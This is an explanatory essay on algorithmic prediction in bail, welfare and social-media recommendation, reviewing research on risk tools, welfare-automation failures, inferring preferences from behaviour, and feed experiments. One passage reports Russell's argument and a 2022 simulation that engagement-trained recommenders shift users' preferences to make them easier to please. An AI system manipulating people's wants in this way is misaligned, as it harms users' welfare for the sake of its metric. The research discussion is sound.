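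But judges also generalise. A judge who considers a 19-year-old with three burglaries a bad risk is relying on memories of other young burglars, which are probably imperfect. Ignoring group differences can also hurt individuals. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) cite research showing that tools that treat women like men may overestimate women's risk of reoffending.

The complaint is more persuasive when it concerns particular kinds of information. The Public Safety Assessment, an American bail tool, uses a defendant's age as well as his criminal history, though he is responsible only for his crimes. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores families reported to a child-protection agency in Pennsylvania, raises a more serious problem. As Wang and colleagues explain, the tool is trained on records of public services, which show when parents get therapy through a public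 programme but not when they get it through private insurance. A poor family can therefore get a higher risk score than a rich one with the same troubles.

It also matters how the authorities use the score. A defendant has a serious complaint if he spends a month in jail because he was grouped with strangers, but he loses nothing if the grouping only gets him a text message about his court date.

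### Seven flaws in predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight, including tools for hiring, credit and child protection. They argue that all eight share the same seven flaws. The table illustrates these flaws with COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in many American courts.

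| Flaw | How it affects COMPAS |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | The score estimates who will miss court, not who would come if reminded |
| The system predicts a stand-in for what matters | Developers can record arrests, but not all crimes |
| The training data don't match the people being judged | Some of the data used to calibrate it date from 2004–05 |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS with 137 |
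| Error rates differ between groups | False alarms fall disproportionately on Black defendants |
| People can't effectively contest the result | Defendants can't see the model or correct the data it uses |
| People adapt their behaviour to the measure | Its questionnaire asks whether a hungry person has a right to steal, and defendants can guess the best answer |

The second flaw is easy to underestimate because a model can have it and still predict accurately. Suppose 30 in every 100 released defendants commit another crime, in a heavily policed district and a quiet suburb alike. Police catch 60 per cent of the offenders in the district and 30 per cent in the suburb, so 18 in every 100 defendants are rearrested in the district and 9 in the suburb. A model trained on these records will rate people from the district as twice as risky. It will predict arrests correctly but imply a difference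 in crime that doesn't exist, and a better algorithm or more data of the same kind will only reinforce that error. The problem is smaller for missed court dates, which courts record directly.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate until the developer or the agency using them answers all seven criticisms. At present, they say, campaigners have to prove harm. They would ask less of a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday, because the stakes are low and customers can go elsewhere.

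Wang and colleagues' evidence is uneven across their eight cases. It is strong for COMPAS, but for Velogica, a life-insurance tool, they had only partial or circumstantial evidence of each flaw. Several of the flaws also affect human decision-makers. Judges see the same arrest records, and they can't foresee a spur-of-the-moment crime either. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative were worse, so the comparison with people matters a great deal. The paper's suggested alternatives include lotteries among qualified applicants and simple public categories, like the age groups that American states used to ration the first COVID-19 vaccines.

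### What people do without the software

Human decisions are often inconsistent. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan describes a criminal justice system in which different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge decides differently from day to day. Judges also release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* explains that judges can see when a released defendant disappears, but nobody can observe whether a jailed one would have come to court. This lopsided feedback may push judges to be harsher than they should be.

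The same gap makes it difficult to compare judges with algorithms. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2018) addressed this using records of about 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained a model to predict who would fail to appear in court, the only risk judges were meant to consider under New York law. Because some judges were more lenient than others with similar cases, the researchers could start with defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was known. They then used the model to choose which of these defendants to jail until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's, and compared the results.

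The model did considerably better than the judges. They released 48.5 per cent of the defendants it rated as the riskiest 1 per cent, and over half of those released failed to appear. In a simulation of the whole city, using the model could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing failures to appear. Such gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. The simulation assumes that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar records. If judges had noticed warning signs that the records left out, the true gains would be smaller, but the estimated gains remained large when the researchers allowed for some of this.

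Tools in use are usually simpler. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, most rely on older statistical methods, and a review of six pretrial tools found AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. An AUC of 0.7 means that if one defendant who later reoffended and one who didn't were picked at random, the tool would give the first a higher score about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

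*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. In the 943 cases where the judge didn't see the tool's recommendation, the tool recommended cash bail 36.5 per cent of the time, and the judge required it 25.2 per cent of the time. Following the tool alone would have produced more errors than the judge made, particularly by requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble. Seeing the recommendation didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate.

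This doesn't contradict the New York study, which simulated a complex model trained on the city's own records. Dane County used a simple points system designed for the whole country, with a local formula that turned its scores into recommendations. The trial's basic error rate also gives equal weight to a needless demand for cash and a missed risk, which is one of the value judgements that Goodman says people have to make.

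Some judges know things that an algorithm doesn't. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 per cent outperformed it in both accuracy and fairness.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

Psychologists compared experts with formulas for decades before anyone proposed using machine learning for bail decisions. Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) and found that simple statistical rules predicted at least as well as clinicians in nearly all of them. Grove and colleagues compared the two methods in 136 studies from medicine and psychology in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). The rules did clearly better in 63 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two did about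 equally well in the other 65. Across 67 studies of mental-health practitioners, statistical methods had a small overall advantage, and they were 13 per cent more accurate in the most stringent comparisons.

One likely reason is that a formula gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, while a clinician may be tired or swayed by an irrelevant detail. But experts can notice things that nobody thought to record, which may matter more in some fields than in others. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) covers 46 comparisons between doctors and rules for diagnosing 13 conditions. The rules missed fewer diagnoses than the doctors in only two comparisons, and in both they raised more false alarms. The review concludes that such rules are rarely superior to a doctor's judgement.

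Whether algorithms predict reoffending better than people depends on how the two are tested. An experiment by Dressel and Farid, which Wang and colleagues use as evidence against COMPAS, found that people with little or no expertise predicted reoffending as well as the software. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms predicted better than people in the three other datasets they examined. The gap was especially large when participants didn't get immediate feedback on their answers. Judges don't get immediate feedback either, so the results without it are probably closer to what happens in court.

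Formulas also have an advantage that doesn't depend on accuracy. A 2014 comment in *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* argues that they are more explicit and public than a judge's reasoning, so voters can control them and experts can improve them. This is true of a published points system but not of COMPAS, whose developer discloses little about how it works. Secrecy may not add much accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that, across a range of tasks, well-designed formulas that people can work out by hand predict about as well as machine learning.

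### Algorithm aversion

People may reject a statistical rule even when it predicts better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this "algorithm aversion". In their experiments, people forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and could earn money by betting on either a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model work, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less willing to bet on it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. In later experiments, the same researchers found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

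People aren't always averse to algorithms. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people tended to trust algorithmic predictions over human judgement, and they worry that published accuracy figures will encourage too much trust. Perhaps people expect a lot from algorithms and so give up on them more quickly after an error.

Algorithm aversion may explain some of the hostility to bail scores, but it is no rebuttal to Weizenbaum or Goodman, since neither argues that machines make too many mistakes. People can also have good reasons to mind a machine's mistakes more than a person's. A badly chosen weight affects people wherever courts use the tool, not just the defendants in one harsh judge's courtroom.

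### Three failures in welfare administration

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It used a crude averaging rule, not AI. The software divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly among the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her tax record would show A$26,000. The software would spread this over the whole year, assign A$1,000 to each fortnight she was on benefits, and treat her as overpaid. She would then have to find old payslips or bank statements to prove otherwise.

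The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people in this way, and a royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The scheme is weak evidence about prediction, because the software predicted nothing, and an official could have made the same mistake by hand. Automation mattered because it removed most of the human checking, and the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The government itself decided to use an unlawful method, to make people disprove their own debts and to continue despite warnings.

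Machine learning had a larger role in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of fraud, and the prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned. Wang and colleagues blame the lack of any proper way to contest the decisions. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authority used a model that learned from past cases to score applications, and passed those with the highest scores to an official for review. The model gave higher scores to applicants who weren't Dutch citizens, which made them more likely to come under suspicion. The official wasn't told why it had picked out a particular family, and so had little basis for checking the model's choice.

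But the authority ruined families by reclaiming a whole year's benefit over small errors, such as a missing signature. Some parents ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. The courts accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019. Many parents came under suspicion because officials were investigating their childcare agency, regardless of the model's output. A model without the citizenship variable would have spread suspicion more fairly, but innocent parents would still have faced the same debts.

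Amsterdam tried to avoid repeating this with Smart Check, a model that used 15 characteristics, excluding nationality, gender and age, to estimate which welfare applications needed a closer look. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw investigated the system in 2025. The city had consulted outside experts and tested for bias. An early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others, so the developers reweighted the training data. In 2023, the city ran a three-month pilot on about 1,600 real applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more applicants than caseworkers did, and was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation.

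Amsterdam's failure is stronger evidence against the technology than the other two, because the city had taken most of the precautions that critics ask for. Removing sensitive characteristics didn't remove the bias, and a correction that worked on old data failed on new applicants. This evidence still comes from only one model and one small pilot. The administration did much better than its Dutch and Australian counterparts, because it tested the system on a limited scale and abandoned it when the results were poor. The project cost roughly €500,000, and the decisions went back to caseworkers, who may have biases of their own.

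## Whether behaviour shows what people want

Courts eventually find out whether a released defendant returned to court. Companies that predict what people want can't check their predictions this way, because they mostly see what people do, and people often do things they would rather not. If behaviour is still a reliable guide, an algorithm can serve people's preferences just by observing them; otherwise, somebody has to decide which behaviour to discount.

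In Brown's example, a man stops at a video for twelve seconds. He may be enjoying it, hating it or being interrupted. Brown adds that the video may only have caught his eye, in which case he might have no preference between it and the one he skipped, prefer the skipped kind, or think both a waste of time and want something else. The right video to show him next depends on which explanation is true.

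A platform usually sees more than one pause, which rules out some of these explanations. If a man stops at fifty similar videos in a month, interruptions are probably not the reason. But he might stop because he loves the videos or because he hates them and can't look away. The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that actions alone don't reveal preferences. In Brown's example, someone who sees a smoker light up can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or is ashamed of having bought another packet.

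### The limits of inference

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a machine couldn't work out what a person wants from behaviour alone, even if it knew exactly what the person would do in every situation. They divide the explanation of anyone's behaviour into a reward function, which scores each outcome by how much the person wants it, and a planner, which is the procedure that turns those wants into actions, including the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions that the two produce together.

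Suppose Ann always picks chess videos over the news. Both of these explanations fit:

- Chess scores 1 and news scores 0, and Ann picks whatever scores highest.
- Chess scores −1 and news scores 0, and Ann picks whatever scores lowest.

Ann may pick chess over the news because she prefers chess and chooses well, or because she prefers the news and always chooses badly. The second explanation reverses both her preferences and her rule for choosing, so it predicts the same choice as the first every time, and no further observation could separate them. She might also want nothing and pick chess by reflex. In fact, whatever an observer assumes she wants, some rule for choosing would lead her to do exactly what she does.

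Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of people's behaviour doesn't help us work out what they want. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation, and their result holds for any reasonable programming language. The explanation on which Ann always chooses badly is hardly longer than the other, since it only adds two reversals. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the realistic explanations are the long ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account of human choice has to include many such quirks, which makes it longer than an account on which people want exactly what they do.

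An observer therefore has to start with some assumption about what people tend to want or what mistakes they make, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. People evidently share many of these, because they judge each other's wants all the time and often agree. Assuming that people usually choose better than chance would let the observer dismiss the idea that Ann secretly prefers the news, but it would not settle whether the man who stops at fifty videos enjoys them or can't help himself.

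In Russell's proposal, human behaviour is the machine's ultimate source of information about preferences. The machine could learn a great deal from behaviour, but its designers would have to supply an account of human error, which it couldn't learn by observation alone. Sunstein's choice engines would need such an account too.

### Two selves and a bowl of crisps

Most recommender systems rely on the assumption that people's behaviour shows what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) examines what happens when a well-meaning platform makes this assumption about people with mixed motives. It compares the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

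In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self decides whether to open the app, and benefits from each video until it has had enough. The impulsive self only reacts to the video on the screen. If that video appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one, even if the reflective self would rather stop.

For example, suppose each video is worth 1.5 to a woman's reflective self and takes up time worth 1, for a net benefit of 0.5. After each video there is a probability q that her reflective self still wants more. If q is 0.9, this interest lasts for 10 videos on average. Any further videos are worth nothing to her but still cost 1 each. Finally, p is the probability that a video appeals to her impulsive self. The averages for a visit are then:

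Videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = 0.5/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

The term p/(1 − p) is the number of videos she watches after she would rather have stopped.

| Feed | q | p | Videos per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More tempting | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Too tempting | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

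A platform that measures only the length of visits would see the same increase, from 10 videos to 14, whether it had made the feed more interesting or more tempting. But the more interesting feed would raise her benefit from 5 to 7, while the more tempting one would cut it to 1. With p at 0.85, a visit would last nearly 16 videos and leave her worse off than staying away. The platform would therefore see her visits get longer until she suddenly stopped opening the app.

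Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform's only goal is to benefit its users, to show that misreading what people want can harm them even without a profit motive. In their model, a moderate amount of temptation can raise both engagement and the benefit to users if the more tempting videos are also more valuable. Some content also doesn't tempt people to consume too much, so the platform can safely keep offering more of it.

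In the model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so return visits may be better evidence of what people want than long visits. In real life, though, habit also brings people back. A bigger limitation is the model's normative assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, which can be wrong. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues point out in *Human bias in algorithm design* that someone may value learning about the economy but feel that sports news is all they can handle after work. That person may be judging their own needs quite well when they choose sports.

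### Self-imposed limits on screen time

If people often use their phones more than they want to, some of them should be willing to restrict themselves. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested this with about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Everyone installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set daily time limits, and any change took effect the next day. In most cases, people who reached a limit couldn't immediately override it.

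Allcott and colleagues ran an experiment in which participants had access to a tool for limiting their app use. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78 per cent set limits strict enough to constrain them and were still using those limits in the final weeks. Access to the tool reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks' access. The experiment also paid some participants $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use, and this group was still using the apps less six weeks after the payments ended. Using these results in an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, caused 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day.

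This is good evidence that the time people spend on an app overstates how much they want to use it. It is also evidence from behaviour, since setting a limit is a choice. Treating the limit as the better guide assumes that what people plan counts for more than what they do while using the phone. That seems reasonable here, because people could have relaxed their limits on any day of the 12 weeks and most kept them.

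The size of the effect is less certain. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note that the surveys guided people through setting limits to match the use they considered ideal. Simply offering the tool would probably have had a smaller effect. The experiment took place in 2020, before short videos became so widespread. Its participants weren't representative of American adults, although reweighting the results to correct for this increased the estimated effect of self-control problems.

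Participants also varied widely around the average. For 22 per cent, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day to their use, while for 13 per cent they added more than 100. About 42 per cent did not want to change how long they spent on their phones, so their screen time may be a fair guide to what they want. Even people who overuse an app may benefit a lot from it. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year for all American social media users, but they cite estimates that a single platform can be worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its users.

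### What Twitter users wanted to see

Screen limits show how long people want to spend on an app, but not what they want to see there. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 about what they wanted to see. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

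Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than those in the newest-first feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the newest-first feed. The algorithm's selection contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and it left users feeling worse about those opponents. In Twitter's internal tests, people had spent more time on the platform when the algorithm ranked their feeds. So for political tweets, what people said they wanted conflicted with what their use of the platform suggested.

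Milli and colleagues conclude that the algorithm doesn't cater to users' stated preferences. Their results support this for political tweets, but not for tweets in general, where the algorithm did slightly better than the newest-first feed. Both differences are small. The comparison may understate the algorithm's influence, since people tend to follow accounts it has already shown them.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed made up of the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based feed, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. A feed that follows people's stated wishes could therefore be more pleasant but also more one-sided. However, the simulation drew on only about twenty tweets per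 user, half of them picked for engagement. With more to choose from, users might have welcomed civil posts from their opponents.

### Biased data and self-fulfilling predictions

Errors in individual choices can become more serious when a company trains a model on millions of those choices. Morewedge and colleagues give the example of Amazon, which trained a hiring algorithm on its own past decisions and found that the algorithm had a gender bias nobody had noticed when looking at the decisions one at a time.

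A model can also treat the effect of a situation as a preference. A model trained on employees in a scheme like Save More Tomorrow, where the money comes out of future raises, would infer a stronger preference for saving than one trained on people who save out of their present pay. On Netflix, people tend to put highbrow films on their watch lists and then stream lowbrow ones, so a system trained only on streaming will learn what they choose in the moment.

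One remedy is to learn from more deliberate behaviour. Morewedge and colleagues cite an audit of Facebook in which an algorithm trained on what people read in their news feeds was more biased against other racial or religious groups than one trained on whom they chose as friends. But deliberate choices can still favour people's own political side, as they did in the simulated Twitter feed.

A company's own recommendations can distort its data as well. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) use the term "performativity" for cases where a prediction influences what it predicts. Such a prediction can be self-fulfilling. Suppose a film service has two thrillers that its viewers would enjoy equally, but it predicts that they will watch the first and puts it at the top of the screen. If 30 per cent of viewers watch the first film and 5 per cent watch the second, the records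 will show a six-to-one preference that comes entirely from the layout.

*The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment on the film site MovieLens in which recommending a film increased viewing by more than exposure alone would explain. The recommendations changed what people believed about the films and made them more certain what to expect. Someone may therefore watch a recommended thriller because she expects it to be good, although her taste in films hasn't changed. The researchers could measure this effect because they randomised which films they recommended to each person. A service that learns only from its usual recommendations has no randomised comparison.

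Researchers commonly justify recommender systems on the grounds that they satisfy people's preferences and so make them better off. *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026) makes the more basic criticism that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are related, and relies on outdated economic theories that conflict with later work in behavioural science and philosophy. Without such an account, correctly predicting that someone will watch a film doesn't show that watching it is good for her, especially if the recommendation was part of the reason she watched it.

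### Whether asking people would solve it

The man who paused for twelve seconds could tell the platform that he hated the video. But an answer is also behaviour, and inferring a preference from it assumes that people answer honestly and know what they want. That assumption is often safe, but not always. Morewedge and colleagues note that people may know they prefer the nachos without being able to explain why, which makes it hard for them to give a system general instructions. More careful methods exist, such as repeatedly asking people which of two options they prefer, but according to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), these take a lot of effort.

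A company can reduce that effort by asking some questions and predicting the remaining answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that uses survey answers to predict which short videos match people's true interests. The formula that ranks the videos combines these predictions with other signals. Meta reports that this improved user retention, so it still judges the model partly by what people do.

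By late 2026, people could also give some feeds direct instructions. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, describes the main controls:

| Platform | What users can do | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Describe their interests and give feedback in their own words | Meta combines these instructions with its existing signals |
| Instagram | Adjust topics across several parts of the app, or reset their recommendations | After a reset, the app starts learning from behaviour again |
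| TikTok | Adjust topics and filter out keywords | Turning a topic down doesn't remove it entirely |

It isn't clear how many people use such controls. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* reports that many users "simply don't see the value in engaging with them". Brown, who quotes this finding, says it applies to older controls, such as a button for seeing fewer posts of a certain kind, and may not apply to a system that people can talk to. In the screen-time experiment, Allcott and colleagues found that 89 per cent of people with access to the limits tried them, but these people had been guided through the set-up. Far fewer would probably try a control buried in a settings menu.

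*Compass* (2026) presents a research system that suggests controls to users. If someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, the system offers to avoid video games in future. This could help people who don't know in advance what to ask for, though the system still relies on behaviour to decide when to offer.

People's instructions and behaviour will sometimes conflict. Trattner imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but her feed keeps showing her content about the illness. Suppose she tells it to stop, and a few days later watches one more video about the illness to the end. If the platform treats her instruction as just another signal, watching that video may start to undo it.

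Trattner argues that when someone explicitly pauses or removes a topic, the platform should respect that choice for the stated period unless the person changes it. The platform could treat requests to "show less" more flexibly. *Better Feeds* (Knight-Georgetown Institute, 2025) also recommends that platforms honour the preferences people set. The two-selves model supports this, since an instruction is more likely to come from the reflective self than a lapse in viewing is. But instructions can go out of date. For example, someone who blocked news about an illness may later need it. A time limit would partly address this problem.

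People can also try to retrain a feed by changing what they click on. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models how far ahead they must think for this to be worthwhile. As in the two-selves model, the user's reflective self decides whether to engage with a recommendation, but impulse determines for how long. In one of his examples, a woman wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her.

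Suppose the listener plays the singer's songs for 30 minutes at a time and calm music for 10. A service that maximises listening time will keep offering the singer's songs unless she accepts them less than one time in three, because below that rate they average less than 10 minutes per offer. Each time she refuses, she misses some music she would have enjoyed a little. The service also needs time to distinguish her from people who do want the singer's songs.

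Shirali proves that retraining benefits only users who give enough weight to later recommendations. The rest end up serving the algorithm's goal. Retraining can require considerable foresight, but users may need much less if they can send a signal that takes a little effort and brings no immediate benefit, such as an extra click on a button. With such a button, the woman could show that she doesn't want the singer without turning the music off. Shirali assumes that users stick to a strategy and that the algorithm makes the best possible use of what they reveal, so real users might find retraining harder.

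## Whether algorithms change what people want

Suppose a listener rejects a distracting singer so that her music service will learn to play calm songs while she works. If the service keeps offering the singer for a year, she may come to want those songs at work, and by following her preferences the service would then be following ones it had helped to create. Whether that would wrong her is a separate question. Researchers have studied whether it happens, in some cases with millions of users.

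### What would count as evidence

Suppose a man joins a video app in January and by June watches far more boxing than before. The app may be showing him more of it. He may have learned something, such as that a boxer from his town is fighting for a title. He may tap on boxing clips out of habit without caring much about them. The app has changed what he wants only if he now prefers boxing to the football he used to watch.

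To show that an app changed what a viewer wants by promoting boxing, a researcher would have to offer him the same clips in January and June, displayed in the same way, and find that he chose differently. The difference would have to last after the app stopped promoting boxing. He would need the same information both times, and the choice would have to be one he couldn't make out of habit, perhaps in an app he had never used. Since tastes change anyway, the researcher would also need a randomly chosen comparison group whose app hadn't promoted boxing.

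This test is strict enough to miss a craving that a feed creates and that fades within the hour, although a craving is a want while it lasts. Political surveys supply much of the evidence, but some of their questions fit the test better than others. People who rank immigration against health care as a government priority state a preference between fixed options, whereas an answer about whether a criminal investigation undermines democracy mixes what people want with what they believe.

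Some well-known research on recommenders measures what they recommend, not what people want. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an audit of YouTube in which 100,000 automated accounts posed as users of various political leanings. The audit found a filter bubble, meaning that YouTube mostly recommended videos like those an account had already watched, and the effect was strongest for right-leaning accounts. It could not test whether recommendations change preferences, because automated accounts have none. Another study, of 800 political channels, found that YouTube's algorithm favoured mainstream and politically neutral content.

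### How a feed could change someone's wants

The simplest mechanism is repeated exposure. In 1968, the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that people rated nonsense words and unfamiliar characters more favourably the more often they had seen them. A feed that repeats a style of music could likewise make people like it more, though people also get tired of songs they hear too often.

A feed can also narrow people's options, like the job site that responds to a woman's clicks by showing her more cleaning jobs. This may eventually narrow what she wants too, since people rarely start to like things they never encounter.

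A third mechanism is social proof, the tendency to treat other people's choices as a guide. In the Music Lab experiment of 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let visitors to a website download songs by unknown bands. When visitors could see how often others had downloaded each song, popular songs became even more popular, and different songs became hits in separate groups of similar people. Like counts and "trending" labels give users similar information. But seeing a high download count may change someone's belief about whether a song is good without changing their taste.

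The last mechanism comes from training an algorithm to maximise clicks. In *Human Compatible*, Russell argued that such an algorithm can do better by making its users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to please. In this invented example, a mixed feed gets 40 clicks a week from a user. A feed full of outrage gets only 30 in the first week, but the user acquires a taste for it, so the number rises by 5 a week until it reaches 60.

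| Period over which training counts clicks | Mixed feed | Outrage feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 40 | 30 |
| 5 weeks | 200 | 200 |
| 10 weeks | 400 | 495 |

A system trained to maximize next week's clicks would show the mixed feed, while one trained to maximize clicks over ten weeks would show outrage. Outrage gets fewer clicks at first but more once the user's taste has changed. Nobody has to intend that change. But the clicks gained later must exceed those lost at the start, so the user's taste has to change quickly enough for this to happen within the period the system is trained on.

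Micah Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, simulated this process in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Recommenders trained for long-run engagement shifted simulated users' preferences in ways that made the users easier to satisfy, and penalizing such shifts reduced the problem. The work was useful in 2022 for demonstrating the incentive, but it couldn't show how easily real people change, because the researchers had built the simulated users to have changeable preferences. Much larger experiments on real people have since appeared.

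### Turning the algorithm off

Around the 2020 American election, academics and Meta staff ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which consenting users saw the newest posts first for three months instead of the algorithm's selection. They spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political knowledge, their polarization on issues and their feelings about the other party did not change significantly.

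Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept the algorithm but made it show people less from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Among 23,377 users, such content averaged 36 per cent of what the treated group saw over three months, compared with 54 per cent for the control group. The researchers found no measurable effect on eight sets of attitudes, including how extreme people's views were and whether they believed false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. Treated users were also more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, which suggests that they didn't want such posts any less. In a third experiment, summarised in Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, reducing reshared content didn't change political attitudes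 either.

Nyhan and colleagues surveyed people while their feeds were still altered, so any short-term effect should have been near its strongest. But the participants had already been using Facebook, many for years. Removing an influence reveals only the part of it that wears off during the experiment, and preferences formed over years may last longer than three months.

The largest experiment of this kind, reported in Kalra's *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), covered 8 million users of an Indian video platform, 2 million of whom got randomly chosen posts instead of a personalised feed. Over a month, those 2 million saw 27 per cent fewer toxic posts, meaning posts that abused or threatened India's Muslim minority. They also spent 35 per cent less time on the platform. When they did see a toxic post, they were 18 per cent more likely to share it. Kalra interprets this as people seeking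 out what they already like even when a platform stops serving it. A survey of over 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes and was precise enough to rule out changes of five percentage points or more.

The random feed increased exposure for users who had previously seen the fewest toxic posts. They saw about 13 in a month instead of 10, but didn't share more of them. This is some evidence that seeing toxic posts didn't make them want more, although three more posts a month is very little extra exposure. Kalra also estimates that cutting exposure to toxic posts by 1 per cent cuts sharing by only 0.16 per cent. That estimate comes from a model that assumes people's preferences are fixed, so it isn't evidence that preferences are fixed.

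### Turning the algorithm on

The X experiment reported by Nature Asia is different because some of its participants weren't using the algorithm when it began. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the final sample of 4,965 people had been using the chronological feed before the experiment.

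Among those 1,206 people, the ones who moved to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. About 25 per cent of them, compared with 20 per cent of those who didn't move, called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, which would make the average person who switched more conservative than about 55 per cent of those who didn't. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change. Among the 3,759 people who had started on the algorithm, turning it off had no detectable effect on these opinions.

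The question about priorities comes closest to passing the test, because everybody ranked the same policy areas. But people answered before leaving their assigned feeds, so the experiment can't show whether their new rankings lasted. Changed beliefs may also explain the new rankings. The algorithm cut news organisations' share of posts from 27 to 11 per cent and showed more posts from political activists. Someone who reads a lot of posts about crime may conclude that crime is rising and rank it higher without caring about it any more than before.

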